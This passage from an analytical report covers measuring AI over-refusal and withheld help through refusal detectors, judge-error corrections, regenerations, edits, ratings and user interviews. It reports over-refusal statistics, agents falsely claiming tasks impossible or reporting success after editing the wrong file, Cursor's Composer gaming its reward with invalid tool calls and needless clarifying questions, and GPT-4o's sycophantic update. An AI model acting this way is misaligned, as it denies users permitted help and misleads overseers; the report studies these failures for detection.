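- Indirect refusal, if it avoided the task without saying no.
- Critical refusal, if it kept refusing and never attempted the task.

At first the judge sometimes continued solving the puzzle instead of grading, so the team rewrote the prompt. In a validation on 400 samples, the judge's labels were 99.0% accurate, but the researcher supplied the correct labels directly, and the paper names GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and gives the score for Sonnet 4 in the next.

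While reviewing these results, the team noticed that some agents gave up and claimed that the puzzle was unsolvable or the software environment was broken, so it widened "indirect refusal" to include these cases. This is a sensible way to find suspicious runs, but some of those agents may have been right. In a search for held-back capability, "stopped early and claimed it was impossible" should probably be a separate label until someone has replayed the task.

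The error rate of phrase matching depends on the material. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal detectors on answers to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed to expose exaggerated caution. Phrase matching agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 90.0% of answers. WildGuard, an open classifier that reads the request along with the answer, agreed on 96.3%.

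*CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) tested a widely used list of thirteen refusal phrases on 4.2 million training examples, each a request with an answer from an older GPT model. A language model judged every example five times. The list found only 6.3% of the examples that the judge marked as noncompliant all five times, and only 12.6% of the examples the list flagged were in that group.

Much of the difference comes from the definition of refusal. Glass and Miron count any answer that doesn't deliver what the user asked for, including a statement that a passage doesn't contain the answer. The phrase lists are designed to recognise stock safety refusals. Deployed traffic contains both kinds, so neither result will apply directly to it.

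Language-model judges also mistake substantive answers for refusals. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 answers that a small model had labelled as refusals, and found by majority vote that 136 (27.2%) contained a substantive answer. Judges are also inconsistent. In Glass and Miron's work, 52% to 60% of the examples flagged in any single pass were not flagged in at least one of the other four.

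Keeping only the examples that the judge flags in all five passes reduces false positives, but it discards many real cases and makes the count less accurate. When human annotators checked examples flagged in just one pass, they considered 55.3% of them noncompliant. Requiring unanimity probably also removes partial answers more often than flat refusals, since partial answers are harder to judge.

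Human reviewers agree well when they have a written codebook. Two annotators gave the same label to 96.7% of a set of 150 examples from Glass and Miron, although one of them had written the codebook. In the XSTest comparison, the annotators disagreed over answers that asked for clarification, or that admitted a limitation and then offered some help. These cases matter most to someone looking for withheld help.

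A reasonable approach is to use keywords to detect fixed software messages and find first examples, a judge to count cases, and people to measure the judge's errors. Keywords are also fast enough to run while an agent works, as a stop-phrase hook did in the Claude Code investigation of spring 2026. The people should read a random sample of unflagged sessions as well as flagged ones, because flagged sessions alone don't show what the judge misses.

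### Refusals in public conversations

Published refusal rates in real chats range from about 2% to more than 30%, and much of the spread comes from differences in models, samples and definitions.

In *RAW*, the largest recent comparison, Kireyev (2026) labelled 354,127 English conversations with 15 models, drawn from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains chats from a 2023 research demo where users picked a model from a list. WildChat contains chats with OpenAI models through a free public chatbot. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, refusals made up 6.3% of the answers from Vicuna-33b and 21.8% of those from Llama-2-13b-chat. In ordinary WildChat traffic, the rates were 1.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, 4.2% for GPT-4o and 5.7% for GPT-4o-mini.

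These rates depend heavily on the judge. Kireyev mainly used labels from one OpenAI model and compared them with WildGuard's. The two agreed on 89% of first answers overall, but among the riskier requests to GPT-4o-mini in ordinary traffic, the OpenAI model labeled 978 answers as refusals and WildGuard labeled 339. Kireyev suspects that GPT-4o-mini often gave soft refusals, such as "I cannot do X, but here is Y". A version of Llama trained only to predict text had 11.8% of its answers counted as refusals, so some of the refusals the judge counts probably don't reflect safety caution.

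The refusal rate can also rise without any change to the model. In a sample of risky requests to one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo, refusals rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Changes in what people asked, as measured by Kireyev, appear to account for the rise. An analyst who saw only the overall rates might have concluded that the developer had made the model more cautious.

Pasch studied 49,938 single-question comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The models refused on ethical grounds in 2.6% of answers and for technical reasons, such as having no live data, in 3.2%. In another 6.9%, they attempted the task but included a disclaimer. Users preferred the ethical refusals in only 8% of comparisons, compared with 16% for technical refusals and 36% for normal answers. They were more forgiving of refusals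 when the request was plainly sensitive.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found a much higher rate of explicit refusals, in 138 of 450 labelled WildChat conversations (30.7%). In these programming chats, people seemed to expect something the assistant might not be able to do, such as running code. The labelling rules left out many users who happily accepted a program instead. This raised the share of refusals, so the figure does not represent programming chats in general. The assistant's stated reasons for refusing were not always correct, which is more relevant to held-back capability than the refusal rate.

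None of these studies measured over-refusal, because they counted correct refusals along with mistaken ones. They also relied on old public chats, whose users were unusually keen on testing limits.

### When most flags are wrong

Pasch's classifier was 88% accurate on its test set. But Pasch drew the labelled answers from comparisons that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry", and 17% of the labelled answers were ethical refusals, compared with 2.6% in the full data. A larger share of the same detector's flags are false when what it looks for is rarer.

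Suppose that 1% of 10,000 conversations contain over-refusal, and that a detector flags 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the rest (its specificity). It flags 90 of the 100 real cases, along with 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 flags (15%) are real, and a report that 5.85% of conversations contain over-refusal would give almost six times the true rate.

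WildGuard found 94.1% of the noncompliant answers in Glass and Miron's human-labelled set, where more than half the answers were noncompliant. But in the full training data, Glass and Miron's strictest label applied to 1.28% of examples, and only 19.5% of the examples WildGuard flagged had that label.

If the error rates are known, an investigator can correct the total. Let $\theta$ be the true share of over-refusals, $q_1$ the sensitivity, $q_0$ the specificity and $p$ the share flagged. Flags come from real cases and from mistakes, so

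$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model judges:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.0585 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.01$$

The correction recovers the true rate of 1%, but it doesn't show which 90 of the 585 flags are real, and it depends on knowing the specificity very precisely. The next table keeps the 585 flags fixed and varies only the specificity the investigator assumes.

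| Assumed specificity | Corrected share of over-refusals |
|---|---|
| 94% | −0.2% |
| 94.5% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 1.0% |
| 95.5% | 1.6% |
| 96% | 2.2% |

An error of one percentage point can reduce the estimate to zero or more than double it. Errors in sensitivity matter far less here. If the investigator believes sensitivity is 80% instead of 90%, the estimate rises only to 1.1%.

Small validation sets can't provide that precision. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. Its judge was right on 91 of 94 negative examples, a specificity of 96.8%. One more mistake would have lowered that by about one percentage point. The researchers sensibly treated negative estimates as zero and calculated uncertainty ranges by repeatedly redrawing both the data and the judge's error rates. In the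 over-refusal example, the investigator would need about 10,000 hand-labelled harmless conversations to keep the error from specificity alone within half a percentage point.

Reading the flagged conversations takes much less work, if the investigator is allowed to read them. Reading all 585 would identify the 90 real cases. Reading 1,000 of the 9,415 unflagged conversations would turn up about one more, which suggests roughly nine in the whole unflagged group and an overall rate close to 1%, with a plausible range of about 0.9% to 1.4%. If the investigator used the same amount of reading to measure specificity instead, the estimate would be uncertain by more than a percentage point either way.

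The unflagged conversations also need checking, because there are so many that even a low miss rate could leave a large number of noncompliant answers undetected. Glass and Miron's annotators found 4 noncompliant answers among 150 that the judge had passed every time. At that rate, the full data would contain about 107,000 missed examples, twice as many as the judge flagged unanimously. Glass and Miron point out that four cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they are enough to show that the flagged list is incomplete.

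An analyst using a system like Clio can't open the 585 conversations, but can measure the judge's errors on public chats or user-submitted feedback and apply the correction to private traffic. This assumes the judge makes the same kinds of error on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies a similar assumption in the practice of reusing one set of error rates for several models.

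There is good reason to doubt that a judge misses refusals at the same rate for every model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time. A judge tuned on one style could easily miss more refusals in the other, and the corrected refusal rate would then differ between models even if they refused equally often.

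### Judges that share the model's blind spots

Another way to remove false flags is to have a second judge read the 585 flagged cases. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 real cases and about 25 false ones, so three-quarters of the remaining flags would be real. But judges' mistakes are rarely independent. Five passes of one model share that model's biases, and a judge related to the deployed model may have learned to be overcautious in the same way.

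Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found evidence of such a bias by having GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B vote on the Chatbot Arena comparisons. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama did, but only 8% when users did. Part of the gap arises because the models declared far fewer ties than users. But even with ties excluded, ethical refusals won about 38% of the time with GPT-4o and about 14% with users.

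After Pasch also adjusted for the length of the answer and how closely it matched the question, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o penalized technical refusals as much as users did, and Llama penalized them more, so the leniency seems specific to ethical refusals. The model judges may still be right, since a correct refusal can annoy a voter, but a judge asked whether an answer was good will probably under-report over-refusal.

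A judge from another developer helps, but judges can also disagree because compliance is poorly defined. Glass and Miron gave a second model the same instructions and 2,000 examples that the first had unanimously called noncompliant, and it agreed on 19.5%. Most of the disagreement was over answers that said the input didn't contain the necessary information, which the second model usually accepted as compliant. Better definitions would probably reduce this disagreement more than a third judge would.

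A judge's scoring form can also hide problems the judge detects if it has no category for them. The judge for Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 simulated conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with order confirmation or cart contents, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice. The automatic pass-or-fail check ignored the scores and failed none of the conversations. In an earlier batch, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects where the same check had flagged nothing. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't estimate the true defect rate from a check that never flags anything.

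An investigator can reduce these problems by giving the judge an "other" category and reading the sessions placed in it. Mixing in sessions whose correct label is known, including refusals that sound responsible but are wrong, also helps. Hiding the assistant's stated reason while the judge decides whether the request was allowed should make the judge less likely to adopt that reason, though none of these studies tested this.

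### Whether the refusal was right

People disagree about this too, and user satisfaction can't settle it. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the assistant's response style explained about 22% of the variation in people's ratings of whether an answer was ethically appropriate, and the user's intent explained almost none. A tactful partial answer to a harmful request could therefore score better than a blunt refusal of it.

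Reviewers should read the request and the developer's rules, and decide whether the rules allow the request, before they see the model's answer. At least two people should do this independently, and the investigator should publish their disagreements along with the total. If both reviewers consider 50 of 200 refusals mistaken and disagree about another 30, the investigator should report that between 25% and 40% were over-refusals. Averaging the reviewers' scores would hide that the rules are unclear for those 30.

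Some refusals are hard to classify. In Kireyev's data, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with an identical request for the synopsis of a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. The one success suggests that the model could write the synopsis, but a reviewer still has to decide whether it should have refused.

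## Reading regenerations, edits and ratings

The ten identical requests for a cartoon synopsis probably came from one person who kept trying after each refusal. An analyst could guess from the repetition in the log, without reading the answers, that this person was dissatisfied. Implicit signals are user behaviours read as feedback, such as regenerating an answer, rephrasing a request, correcting the model, interrupting it, editing or deleting its work, or leaving. They can expose failures that a search for refusals misses. When the agent edited the wrong file and reported success, nothing in its answer looked suspicious, but a programmer deleting the edit ten minutes later would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

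### The regenerate button

Many chat products have a button that asks the model for another answer to the same message. The log can record the click, its time and both answers. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines the retry rate as the share of a chatbot's responses that users regenerated at least once.

Suppose a programmer asks a chat assistant what a website should display when it rejects a forged login token. The assistant suggests "Your session has expired. Please sign in again", and the programmer clicks regenerate.

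| Why the programmer clicked | What else the log might contain |
|---|---|
| The answer was bad, because the token was forged, not expired | A correction in the next message |
| They were curious whether the model would write the same thing twice | No further message, and neither answer copied |
| They wanted several versions to choose from | More clicks in a row, then a copy of the first version |
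| The text froze halfway | A connection error or a cut-off answer |

Only the first explanation is about the quality of the answer. Other log entries can sometimes help identify which explanation applies, but not if the programmer clicks once and does nothing else.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that every retry meant dissatisfaction. They studied Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Many retries there are probably for variety, since a user can regenerate a story until it takes a turn they like. The researchers trained small models to predict users' reactions, had the chatbot write four responses to each message, and sent the one with the best predicted reaction. Over 30 days, they compared groups of new users whose chatbot had this filter with a group whose chatbot did not.

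| Reaction the filter predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The filter trained on retries barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention by twice as much as the filter trained on continued talking did. Retries therefore seem to carry information that conversation length lacks. This is better evidence than a correlation in old logs, because the groups used different versions of the chatbot over the same period. But the test measured whether people came back to an entertainment app, which is weak evidence about whether a regenerated answer to a programming question was wrong. The figures are also changes relative to a baseline, so they don't show how common retries are.

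### What people type next

When a user rephrases a request or corrects the model, the log contains only another message, so someone has to decide whether it is feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such messages into five kinds. The examples below show what each might look like after a model fails to fix a login problem.

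| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing | "I need the login test to pass." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error and how to fix it | "No, the bug is in the session code." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error only | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Did you run the test?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thanks, that works." | 9 |

One of the researchers read 300 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and excluded any that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared in 77 of the remaining 223. Other kinds of feedback outnumbered praise by ten to one. The researchers sensibly suggest that this is because correcting a model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has little practical use. A lack of praise is therefore not a sign of a bad answer.

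Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same categories and found far more feedback. In 34 random WildChat conversations, they counted 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback. Much of the difference probably depends on what readers count as feedback. Liu and colleagues give "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as an example, but it could just as well be a request for the next step in the work.

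Automatic detection was poor in both studies. The model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every message after the first, 61% of its flags were correct and it found 36% of the feedback. Newer models would probably do better, but people also disagree about these messages. On the simple question of whether a message was feedback, agreement between human readers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 in the first study and 0.70 in the second, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

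Even a real correction may not mean the model made a mistake. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has corrected an answer that was fine when the model gave it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model judge which complaints would apply to anyone who asked the same question. It judged that 47.9% would, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its judgments. An analyst who counts every correction as a model failure could therefore report about twice as many failures as there were.

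Complaints are also a bad way to find refusals. Liu and colleagues sampled three groups of 1,000 responses from each of two chat collections: responses that drew negative feedback, responses that drew praise, and random responses. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, with no meaningful difference between the groups. They found refusals by clustering similar answers, which may have missed polite partial refusals. Still, a refusal detector is a better starting point for finding over-refusal. Some users praised the model for going along with requests it should have declined, so praise can be a sign of the opposite problem.

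Liu and colleagues had a stronger model answer users' requests from scratch, and an automatic scorer compared the new answers with the original ones. It chose the new answer 88% of the time for random responses and 86% for those that had drawn complaints. By this measure, responses that drew complaints had no more room for improvement than random ones. But a win rate doesn't measure the size of the improvement, and the scorer wasn't given the users' complaints.

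Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) reply directly, arguing that the judges are at fault. They planted errors in 500 good answers, four kinds for each. One such error deleted a condition from a database command, so that the command erased every account. They then asked a model to improve the answer, with or without feedback explaining the problem, and repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints.

| Model and material | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
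|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. For real complaints to the larger model, a judge that compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback chose the fixed one only 34% of the time. An automatic comparison can therefore miss the improvement the user asked for.

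The results for planted errors are convincing, since the researchers knew what was wrong and human checks agreed well with the automatic ones (a kappa of 0.81). The results for real complaints are less convincing, because the kappa was only 0.24 and revisions were judged on whether they addressed the complaint, which favours a model that had read it. In the third row, the larger model resolved 70% of real complaints when told only to improve the answer, so a better answer was often easy to produce. But other models had written those answers, and only a controlled rerun of the original model could show that it had held something back.

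The largest study to infer satisfaction from the user's next message is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that Chatterji and colleagues published in September 2025 with data from OpenAI. They labelled each interaction good, bad or unknown according to what the user wrote next (Solveo, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*). By mid-2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones; the ratio was about seven to one for self-expression and about two to one for technical help and for multimedia (eDiscovery Today, *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025).

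Poor ratings on technical work may not mean that ChatGPT holds back most there, because technical users may notice more of the bad answers. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, while someone who wanted to talk about their day has no such test. The quality label is also unreliable. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the researchers validated their classifiers on 149 conversations, and human readers judging interaction quality agreed with a kappa of 0.13, barely above chance. Users' direct feedback gives the broad comparisons some independent support. In a passage that National Review quotes, the researchers report that messages asking for information or advice scored higher than requests to produce something, both on the classifier and in that feedback.

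### Interrupting and leaving

Users can also stop a model while it is writing or acting, and the log then records the time and the unfinished output. Stopping a coding agent because it opened the wrong file is about as clear a complaint as a log can contain. But users might also stop a model because the half-written answer already has what they need, or because they noticed a mistake in their own request. Their next message often shows why they stopped it. The Claude Code investigation of spring 2026 used interrupt rates in coding logs as part of its evidence.

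Leaving is harder to interpret because users leave after a success as well as after a failure. For one training label, Irvine and colleagues counted the last response before a user left as a failure. That may suit an entertainment app, but a programmer whose test now passes has no reason to write again. People also leave for reasons unrelated to the answer. When the researchers delayed Chai's responses by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

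Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to estimate how many failures draw no complaint. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations, and it found failures in 62,557. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these and a clear sign in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed. The most common pattern was "the walkaway", in which the user stops replying. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) lists signs of this pattern, including an unresolved goal, a final answer that doesn't fully meet the need, and no later message from the user.

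These percentages are probably too high for conversations in which the user had a real chance to react. Nearly two-thirds of the conversations had only one user message, so the user never sent a second message that could contain a complaint. In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. The failure labels also depend on a model's judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the labels when both worked from the same short list of signals that models had already extracted, but on only 86% when they worked from the transcripts.

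Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. These models failed much less often. Most of their failures were still invisible, but that was almost guaranteed because no user was there to react to the new answers. The study also can't show how people respond to an outright refusal, because the researchers had removed conversations that contained only refusals.

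Despite these caveats, users probably let many failures pass without comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an older sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, in which annotators marked 48 errors and users gave feedback 11 times. If users don't comment on half or more of all failures, a list of candidates built from complaints will miss those failures and over-represent the kind of person who complains.

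### Accepted, edited and deleted code

Coding tools can record what people do with a model's work as well as what they write about it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simple version for code completion, where an editor displays a suggestion and the programmer presses Tab to insert it, which counts as acceptance. The software reports a rejection if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a suggestion can be counted as rejected while the programmer is still reading it.

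Acceptance rates don't show whether users keep the suggestions they accept. GitHub originally tuned Copilot, its code completion tool, for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company now also optimises for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep, which rose by 20% with its new model.

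Survival is a better signal than acceptance, but it can also mislead. A programmer may delete good code because the plan changed, and bad code may survive because nobody looks at it again. The agent's edit to the wrong file, for example, could remain for years without doing any harm.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It is meant to measure how much work a correction took. Suppose the agent's repair accepts a token when `signature != expected`, but should accept it when `signature == expected`. The edit distance is 1, and until someone makes that edit the website lets in forged tokens. If the programmer instead renames `token` to `login_token` in 40 places as a matter of taste, the distance is 240, though the editor does it with one command. A large distance is a reason to look at a session, but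 the time until the programmer's last correction is probably a better guide to how much work the correction took.

Companies also train models on these signals. Cursor makes a code editor with a completion model called Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards actions that earn a higher numerical reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

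$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible follow-up suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 30% of them.

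| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions made | 1,000 | 790 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 38.4% |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

With 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions barely changes, whatever the starting rate, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Programmers got roughly the same amount of help with fewer distractions, which is an improvement, but not the one a reader might infer from the 28% rise. An acceptance rate is an average over the suggestions a tool makes, so dropping those that are less likely than average to be accepted raises the rate even if no single suggestion gets better.

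The acceptance rate can therefore rise while a tool withholds help. Under the simplified reward, the model doesn't show a suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance, so the programmer misses the one in five they would have accepted. That may be a good trade-off, but the acceptance rate doesn't reveal the loss to an investigator. Accepted suggestions per hour of coding would be a fairer measure.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a version trained on users' reactions as often as every five hours. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The delay before answers also fell by 10.3%, so faster answers may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

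The same training also taught Composer to hold back. The company had been discarding examples with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Left unchecked, this would have made edits much rarer. The team noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

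This is the clearest case so far of user signals causing the problem that investigators hope to use them to find. A programmer using that version would have got unnecessary questions instead of fixes. If the company measures persistence as the share of edits that users keep, the figure could have looked healthy throughout, because users tend to keep cautious edits. The rate of editing revealed the problem, so investigators should always track both how much a model attempts and how well those attempts turn out.

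Cursor has since released Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 rivals GPT-5.5 at coding for a lower price. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer jobs, but also clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result.

### When people prefer the worse answer

When Chai collected explicit star ratings, the rare low ratings were more useful for training a response filter than the common high ones. Chai asked for ratings on 5% of responses. Of the ratings it received, 84.3% were the maximum of four stars and 1.6% were one star. A filter trained to avoid responses with one or two stars made conversations 9.8% longer. One trained to pick four-star responses made them 1.2% longer, which was within the margin of error.

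High ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training reward. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. It believes the new rewards weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

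Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went with the positive results. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. The episode doesn't quite prove that, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, and user feedback also helped expose the problem after release. But the episode does show that a worse model can get a better average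 rating.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in ratings of Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could leave the user with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect the user's own values. For example, some people asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, including emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations.

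The researchers then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up more often than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or taken on judgements that weren't theirs, and those signs often included regret. People seem to mark an answer down once they recognise the harm, but someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory usually doesn't recognise it.

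Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that each rating covered a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them. The study therefore doesn't show that the harmful parts earned the approval, but it does give investigators good reason not to treat a thumbs-up as proof that the model helped. Suppose a model writes out the exact message for a user to send to an ex-partner, and the user rates it highly, sends it and regrets it the next day. A judge who asks what would have served that person might find a large shortfall that the rating doesn't reflect.

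This problem is probably worst in personal conversations. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of people seeking personal guidance, in which a classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Programmers can also misjudge quality, for example when they thank an agent for fixing the wrong file, but they will eventually notice that the test still fails.

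Low ratings have the opposite weakness, because responses that users rate low will include correct refusals as well as bad answers. Users in Pasch's Chatbot Arena data rarely preferred ethical refusals, some of which must have been right.

### Ranking sessions for review

Ordinary code can compute most of these signals without anyone reading a conversation, so an investigator can easily use them to decide what to review first. The investigator should begin by moving sessions with connection errors and cut-off answers to a separate list, since these may reveal a technical fault but give little information about the model's answers. Rates should be compared within one kind of task, because ten regenerations are ordinary when someone is naming a product but strange when someone is fixing a test.

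The weight of each signal should come from a random sample that people have reviewed. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 coding sessions and decide that 50 are worth replaying. The programmer deleted the agent's edit within a day in 20 of those 50 (40%) and in 95 of the other 950 (10%), so deletion is four times as common in the sessions worth replaying. If corrections appear in 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, they are three times as common.

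When a session contains both a correction and a deletion, the investigator should count how often the two signals occur together. If 10 of the 50 sessions worth replaying and 38 of the other 950 contain both, the probability that a session with both is worth replaying is 10 in 48, or 21%. That is about four times the starting rate of 5%, so these sessions belong near the top of the list. Multiplying the starting odds of 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, by the signals' separate figures of 4 and 3 would give 12 to 19, a probability of about 39%. This is too high because it assumes the signals are independent, and one bad edit often causes both.

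The investigator should rank sessions by how often reviewers found that combination of signals worth replaying, and use the ranking only to choose which sessions to review. The 21% is the chance that a session deserves a closer look. It doesn't measure the shortfall, because no signal records what a better setup would have produced. A programmer who regenerates an answer twenty times may want something that no allowed setup can deliver, in which case the shortfall is zero. The session where the programmer thanked the agent for editing the wrong file may have a large shortfall and still rank at the bottom. The investigator should therefore spend part of the reviewing time, perhaps a fifth, on randomly chosen sessions with no signals.

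## Asking users, and finding the requests they never make

Even a random sample of sessions includes only requests that people made. When a programmer fixes the login test by hand, there is no session to review. Another programmer might thank the agent on Friday and discover its mistake on Monday, so the session wrongly looks like a success. Investigators need to talk to users to learn about these cases.

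### What people can add to a log

Suppose the log of the login-token repair contains a request, two edits and a thank-you. The programmer could add that the website was due to go live that evening, so a temporary workaround would have been enough, and that a colleague rejected the change on Monday. They might also mention fixing four other failing tests by hand because the agent had wasted an hour of their time the month before.

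Anthropic (2025) built an interview tool for much the same reason. Its usage analysis covered what happened inside conversations with Claude, but not what people did with the answers afterwards or what they wanted to change. There are several ways to ask, and they recover different things:

| Method | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | The user's goal, what happened afterwards, why they gave up | Slow, and relies on memory |
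| Survey | How common a problem is among those who answer | Those who answer may be unusual |
| Diary | Tasks done without the model, noted the same day | People tire of it and stop |
| In-product report | The session itself, with permission to read it | Comes only from people annoyed enough to send one |

In-product reports, such as those sent through Claude Code's feedback command, are probably the most useful to an engineer. Users can also explain in them what they wanted, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. A diary is the best way to find tasks that people never bring to the model, because hardly anyone remembers a week later which small jobs they did by hand.

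Surveys are cheap, but a low response rate can badly distort their results. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about AI tools, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Suppose an investigator emails 10,000 users, 2,000 of whom (20%) had a serious failure last month. If 5% of those 2,000 reply, and 1.25% of the other 8,000, the investigator receives 100 replies from each group. The overall response rate is 2%, and half the respondents report a failure. Emailing more people at the same response rates would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would stay near 50% when the true rate is 20%.

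### An interview about the last failure

"How good is the agent at fixing tests?" is a poor interview question, because the answer will be an opinion that nobody can check. Asking about one particular failure gives the investigator something to test. A 20-minute interview could go like this:

1. When did the model last give you less than you needed? Can you open that session now?
2. What were you trying to get done, and who was it for?
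3. Can you show me the request, the answer and the files? (The interviewer notes the date, model, software version and effort setting.)
4. What did you do next, and how long did it take? Can I see the finished work?
5. What did you know that the model had no way of finding out?
6. What was the last task you did yourself after thinking of giving it to the model? What stopped you?
7. May we run the request again?

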